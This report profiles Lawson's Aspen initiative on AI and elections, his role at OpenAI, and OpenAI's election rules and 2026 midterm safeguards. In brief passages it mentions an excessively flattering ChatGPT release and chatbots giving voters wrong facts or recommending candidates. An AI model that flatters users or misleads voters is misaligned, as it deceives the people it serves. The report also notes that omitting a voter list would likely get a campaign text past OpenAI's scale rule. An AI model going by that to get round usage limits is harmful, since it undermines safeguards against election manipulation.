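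His worries about targeted suppression are harder to judge. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that foreign governments had built copycat news sites filled with apparently AI-written stories, and that activists had used AI to try to suppress votes. So some of the methods he described were used, but that doesn't mean they kept anyone from voting. The lack of known harm is also weaker evidence here than it is for presidential deepfakes, because false texts in one neighbourhood or a fake recording in a mayoral race could easily go unnoticed. Lawson worried about them for that reason, but it also makes his claim difficult to refute, which is a reason for caution about it.

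Research on persuasion gives some reason to doubt the larger fears. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argued that AI's influence on the 2024 elections had been overestimated, partly because votes are hard to change by any method. They cited researchers who analyzed 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine more experiments by those researchers gave the same average. In another study, an eight-month social media campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had small effects on turnout. In a third, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how much people liked the candidates.

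These experiments measured the effect of ordinary campaigning, so they do not test Lawson's main scenario, in which voters are misled by false facts. A voter who wrongly believes that the polling place has moved can miss the election without any change in political views. Studies of advertisements also do not show how well an AI can persuade in a live conversation, which may be considerably more effective. The small turnout effect is consistent with his point that small changes in turnout in a few places can decide even large contests.

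To illustrate alarmist prediction, Simon and Altay also quoted a line from a 2024 Aspen Digital source that anybody who wasn't worried was "not paying attention". They did not attribute it to Lawson, whose own forecasts were more measured.

After the election, Aspen Digital's own review of the year, *The First AI Elections* by Latkowski and Schiller, accepted that AI had not caused outsized disruption. It also stated that a fake recording had cost a Slovak candidate the 2023 election, a claim that goes well beyond the evidence. Schneier on Security called the recording's effect unclear, and Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center told NPR only that there was "a plausible case" for one. Lawson did not co-write the review.

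### Was it right to rely on voluntary action?

The checklists called for companies to ban local voter suppression in their rules, invest in safety staff and open channels for officials to report false claims. They had no legal force, so a company faced no penalty for ignoring them or for adopting the measures and later dropping them.

Some companies did relax their policies. In July 2024 the elections director of Durham County, North Carolina, learned that a Facebook post was spreading the false claim that a poll worker's mark would invalidate a voter's ballot. Facebook had labelled similar posts as false in 2020 but no longer did, according to Salon's *Election misinformation is going viral on Facebook while Zuckerberg makes amends* (2024). Google and OpenAI did not allow AI-generated images and videos of public figures in 2024, but by late 2025 AI companies were "quietly abandoning the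 guardrails", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Lawson had anticipated part of this problem, saying on the May panel that attention would fall after the election, even though later elections would face more sophisticated AI tools.

The initiative's best defence is that it had only ten months. At the launch, Aspen Digital said it did not expect comprehensive federal regulation before the election, and Congress had passed no law on AI in campaigns when the FCC acted in February. The First Amendment also limits what a statute can do, because it protects many false political statements. Under those conditions, asking companies to act voluntarily was reasonable for 2024, though it is less convincing as a long-term approach.

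Election offices are often tiny, and many counties do not have the staff to monitor social media throughout an election, as the council recommended. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (2024) drew on exercises in which participants worked through imagined attacks. It found that AI mostly made existing problems worse, so offices could adapt the plans they already had. It also recommended that technology companies and other large organisations take on more of the work, because officials lacked the time and money. When the checklists came out, Nelson similarly said that the country already placed "a huge burden" on local officials.

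It is also unclear how much the initiative achieved. Latkowski and Schiller wrote that early collaboration had played "a critical role" in reducing harm, and that Aspen's encouragement had contributed to an accord in which 20 technology companies promised in February 2024 to manage deceptive AI election content. They gave no evidence that any company or election office had acted differently because of the initiative. The companies signed the accord only about six weeks after the initiative launched, so it had little time to influence them. The quiet election does not settle the question either, because Simon and Altay's explanation, that voters are hard to sway, would account for it even if Aspen's work had no effect.

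## What is his role at OpenAI?

Lawson's Atlantic Council profile lists him as OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk. He still held that role on 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, when WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) quoted him on the company's preparations. In 2025, Stanford Law School listed him as a speaker at its FutureLaw conference and said he "leads product policy work at OpenAI".

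These may be two jobs or two descriptions of one. The Stanford wording doesn't mean he ran the whole product policy department. In an episode about this kind of work, the host of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, introduced Brian Fuller as "a product policy leader at OpenAI" too (Frazier and Fuller, 2025).

Lawson joined OpenAI between mid-2024, when he was still running the Aspen initiative, and the 2025 conference. He did not co-write Aspen's review of the 2024 elections, which is weak evidence that he had already left Aspen by then. No biography explains what "civic and strategic risk" covers. His known public statements in the job are all about elections, which accounts for "civic", but the meaning of "strategic" is unclear.

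### What product policy staff do

According to Fuller, product policy staff at OpenAI have two main tasks. They advise the teams that build products, and they are responsible for the rules on what users may ask for. Fuller trained as a lawyer and says he cannot usefully read code, so the job doesn't require an engineer.

A review begins when a team has an idea for a product and sketches its features. Product policy staff then bring together people from across the company to think of everything that could go wrong. The staff list the risks in a large table and propose a remedy for each. The remedies have to be affordable and compatible with what the team wants to build. Staff test them before release, and if a test fails, they try again.

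Fuller said he had never seen this process fail. But Frazier had just asked him about an excessively flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had released. Either the review missed that problem or nobody was looking for it. Fuller replied that staff started working on a solution as soon as the company knew, but that does not explain how the model passed the review.

He also said that the biggest influences on his department's decisions are the company's long-term business goals and what governments are doing or considering. For ChatGPT, the main business goal is to have more people use it. Product policy is therefore not an independent check on the company, and someone in Lawson's position has to argue for safeguards while working with colleagues who want the product to grow.

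### The rules on elections

The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* in force in November 2025 bans impersonation, deceit, political campaigning, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. According to Fuller, product policy staff are responsible for these rules, but Lawson's part in writing them is unknown.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define prohibited campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use ChatGPT for internal work such as planning events, summarising polls or complying with election law. The restrictions apply to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

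Suppose a volunteer for a mayoral candidate uploads a list of 400 voters, with their ages and addresses, and asks ChatGPT to write each of them a short text message asking for their vote. The rules prohibit this because the messages support a candidate and 400 personalised versions are clearly "scaled". The volunteer would break the rules even after reading every message before sending it, because the ban covers individualised messages "even if a human reviews them". Asking ChatGPT which voters should hear about schools and which about crime would break a separate rule against matching messages to individual people.

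The volunteer could instead ask for help with a speech or a script to read on doorsteps, since a person would deliver the words. ChatGPT could also suggest slogans or summarise a local poll.

It is less clear what happens if the volunteer asks for one text message and sends it to all 400 people. OpenAI lists campaign texts as a prohibited example, but the definition depends on scale, and the company gives no number. A mass text probably breaks the rules however many versions there are. But ChatGPT cannot detect how many people will receive a message that someone copies into a phone, so a volunteer who leaves out the voter list and asks for a friendly note to a neighbour would probably get one.

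OpenAI set these limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is sensible, but the limits do the most harm to the campaigns with the least money. A large campaign can pay people to write its messages, whereas a candidate for a town council often can't.

The bans on interference and demobilization cover false information about voting. In October 2026 OpenAI added a safeguard that makes ChatGPT draw a cartoon instead of a realistic image when a user asks for a picture that shows election interference or might discourage voting. For example, someone who wanted a photograph of a huge queue outside a polling place, to go with the kind of false text message that Aspen's council had warned about in 2024, would get an illustration that few people would mistake for evidence. Using the cartoon to keep people from voting would still break the rules.

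This is a good compromise, because it leaves room for satire and doesn't require ChatGPT to guess the user's intentions. But it does nothing about false claims in plain text, which had worried Lawson most at Aspen.

### The 2026 midterms

Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reported OpenAI's plans for the midterms on 27 May. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) details the measures and includes an update from 20 October. It does not name Lawson, so the measures are best attributed to the company.

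The most important change for ordinary voters is where ChatGPT gets its answers. Democracy Works, a non-profit, compiles registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements with state and local officials. ChatGPT now shows this information directly, with links to official sites. After the polls close, it shows live vote counts from the Associated Press. In 2024, it responded to questions about results by pointing people to other sources (OpenAI, 2024).

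OpenAI also offered state election authorities and registered makers of voting systems free access to its security tools to help them find weaknesses in their software. To help people identify AI images, it added an invisible watermark to pictures from ChatGPT and previewed a public site that checks for it. The site can only recognise images from OpenAI's tools, so a negative result doesn't show that a picture is genuine. The company refused political advertisements for this election cycle.

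OpenAI supported two bills in Congress. One would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal agency write voluntary guidelines for election offices. As the company describes them, neither bill would place any new duty on AI developers, so it gave up little by supporting them.

Several of these measures resemble what Aspen's council asked of companies in 2024, especially the ban on discouraging voters and the use of official information. The council also wanted companies to give election officials a channel for reporting false claims, which a county clerk would need if ChatGPT were giving out the wrong closing time for the polls. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings for officials but no such channel.

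Lawson spoke to the press for OpenAI's Election Operations Center, which the press called a "war room". WPXI, citing Politico, reported that it was to operate until all the votes had been counted. Lawson told Politico that the centre brought OpenAI's teams together "to respond quickly to emerging issues and enforce our policies". He also told NBC News that it would help users find out when, where and how to vote. *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the staff were watching for misbehaviour by the company's own models as well as by users. None of these reports says that Lawson ran the centre.

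In *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, Newton (2026) called the approach "an old playbook", presumably because social media companies had used such rooms in earlier elections. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* noted that some people found the technology companies' 2024 promises inadequate.

#### Did voters get accurate answers?

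Two reports from just before the election give reason for doubt. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers that seven AI services, including ChatGPT, gave to common voter questions in 63 closely fought races. Some of the information about voting and candidates was wrong or out of date, accuracy differed substantially between services, and there were significant gaps between English and Spanish answers. The study came out six days after OpenAI announced that the Democracy Works information was live, so many of the answers probably predate the announcement. The study is therefore better evidence of the problem than of whether OpenAI's remedy worked.

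In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR on 2 November, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and even recommending candidates. According to a Pew Research Center survey that NPR cited, about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. Even a low error rate could therefore affect many voters. Election officials were cautious about voters relying on chatbots, though ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) found that some saw an opportunity in them.

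### Do moves like his help or weaken oversight?

Like Lawson, others at OpenAI came from Meta or non-profit groups. Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse of its models, co-founded the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and later led threat intelligence at Meta, according to his OpenAI biography. His colleague Albert Zhang came from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank.

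The argument for such moves is that companies need people who understand the institutions their products affect. OpenAI made this case in November 2026 when it hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the US Army, partly to help its staff understand what national security institutions need. The argument applies well to elections, because a product review depends on people imagining what could go wrong, and someone who has worked on a case of absentee ballot fraud will think of dangers that an engineer would not.

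It is harder to establish whether such people have any influence. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* that Sarah Yager, who holds that position, had suspected her job might be a publicity stunt but later said she'd had some early success in making the technology safer. Her initial doubts make her claim more believable, though she is still describing her own employer. Lawson has given no comparable account.

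Critics see such hires as a way for companies to gain political influence. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, has published a hostile profile of Chris Lehane, who handled political opposition for Airbnb and worked in the crypto industry before becoming OpenAI's vice president of global policy in August 2024. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had chosen Dean Ball, who designed the Trump administration's AI plan, to lead a new policy team before its stock market listing. Driscoll joined only two months after leaving the Pentagon (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*).

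Lawson's move to OpenAI gives little reason for the usual fear that officials will go easy on a company that might later employ them, because he left government at least five years before joining and the State Board had no authority over AI companies. His move from Aspen raises a more serious question, because the initiative he directed there told AI companies what they should do about elections, and an OpenAI employee sat on its advisory council. There is no evidence that its advice favoured OpenAI. But at Aspen he could publicly question the policies of any company, including OpenAI, whose policies he now explains.

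Fuller said that OpenAI consults a small group of outside advisers, and that when it needs one of them often, "it's a lot easier to just hire that person". Hiring advisers is fair to them, because they get paid properly. But it also means the most useful outside experts are the most likely to become employees, and non-profits, which usually pay less, have to replace them.

How much this matters depends on what the remaining outsiders can check. They can ask ChatGPT thousands of questions about voting and count the mistakes without anyone's permission, as the researchers in Gardner's report did. But they can't see how many banned campaign messages it writes or how often OpenAI acts against a user, so they rely mainly on the company's own reports for that. In 2024 OpenAI said it had found no US election influence operation that used its models to go viral or build a lasting audience. This may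 well be true, but only OpenAI had the records to check it.
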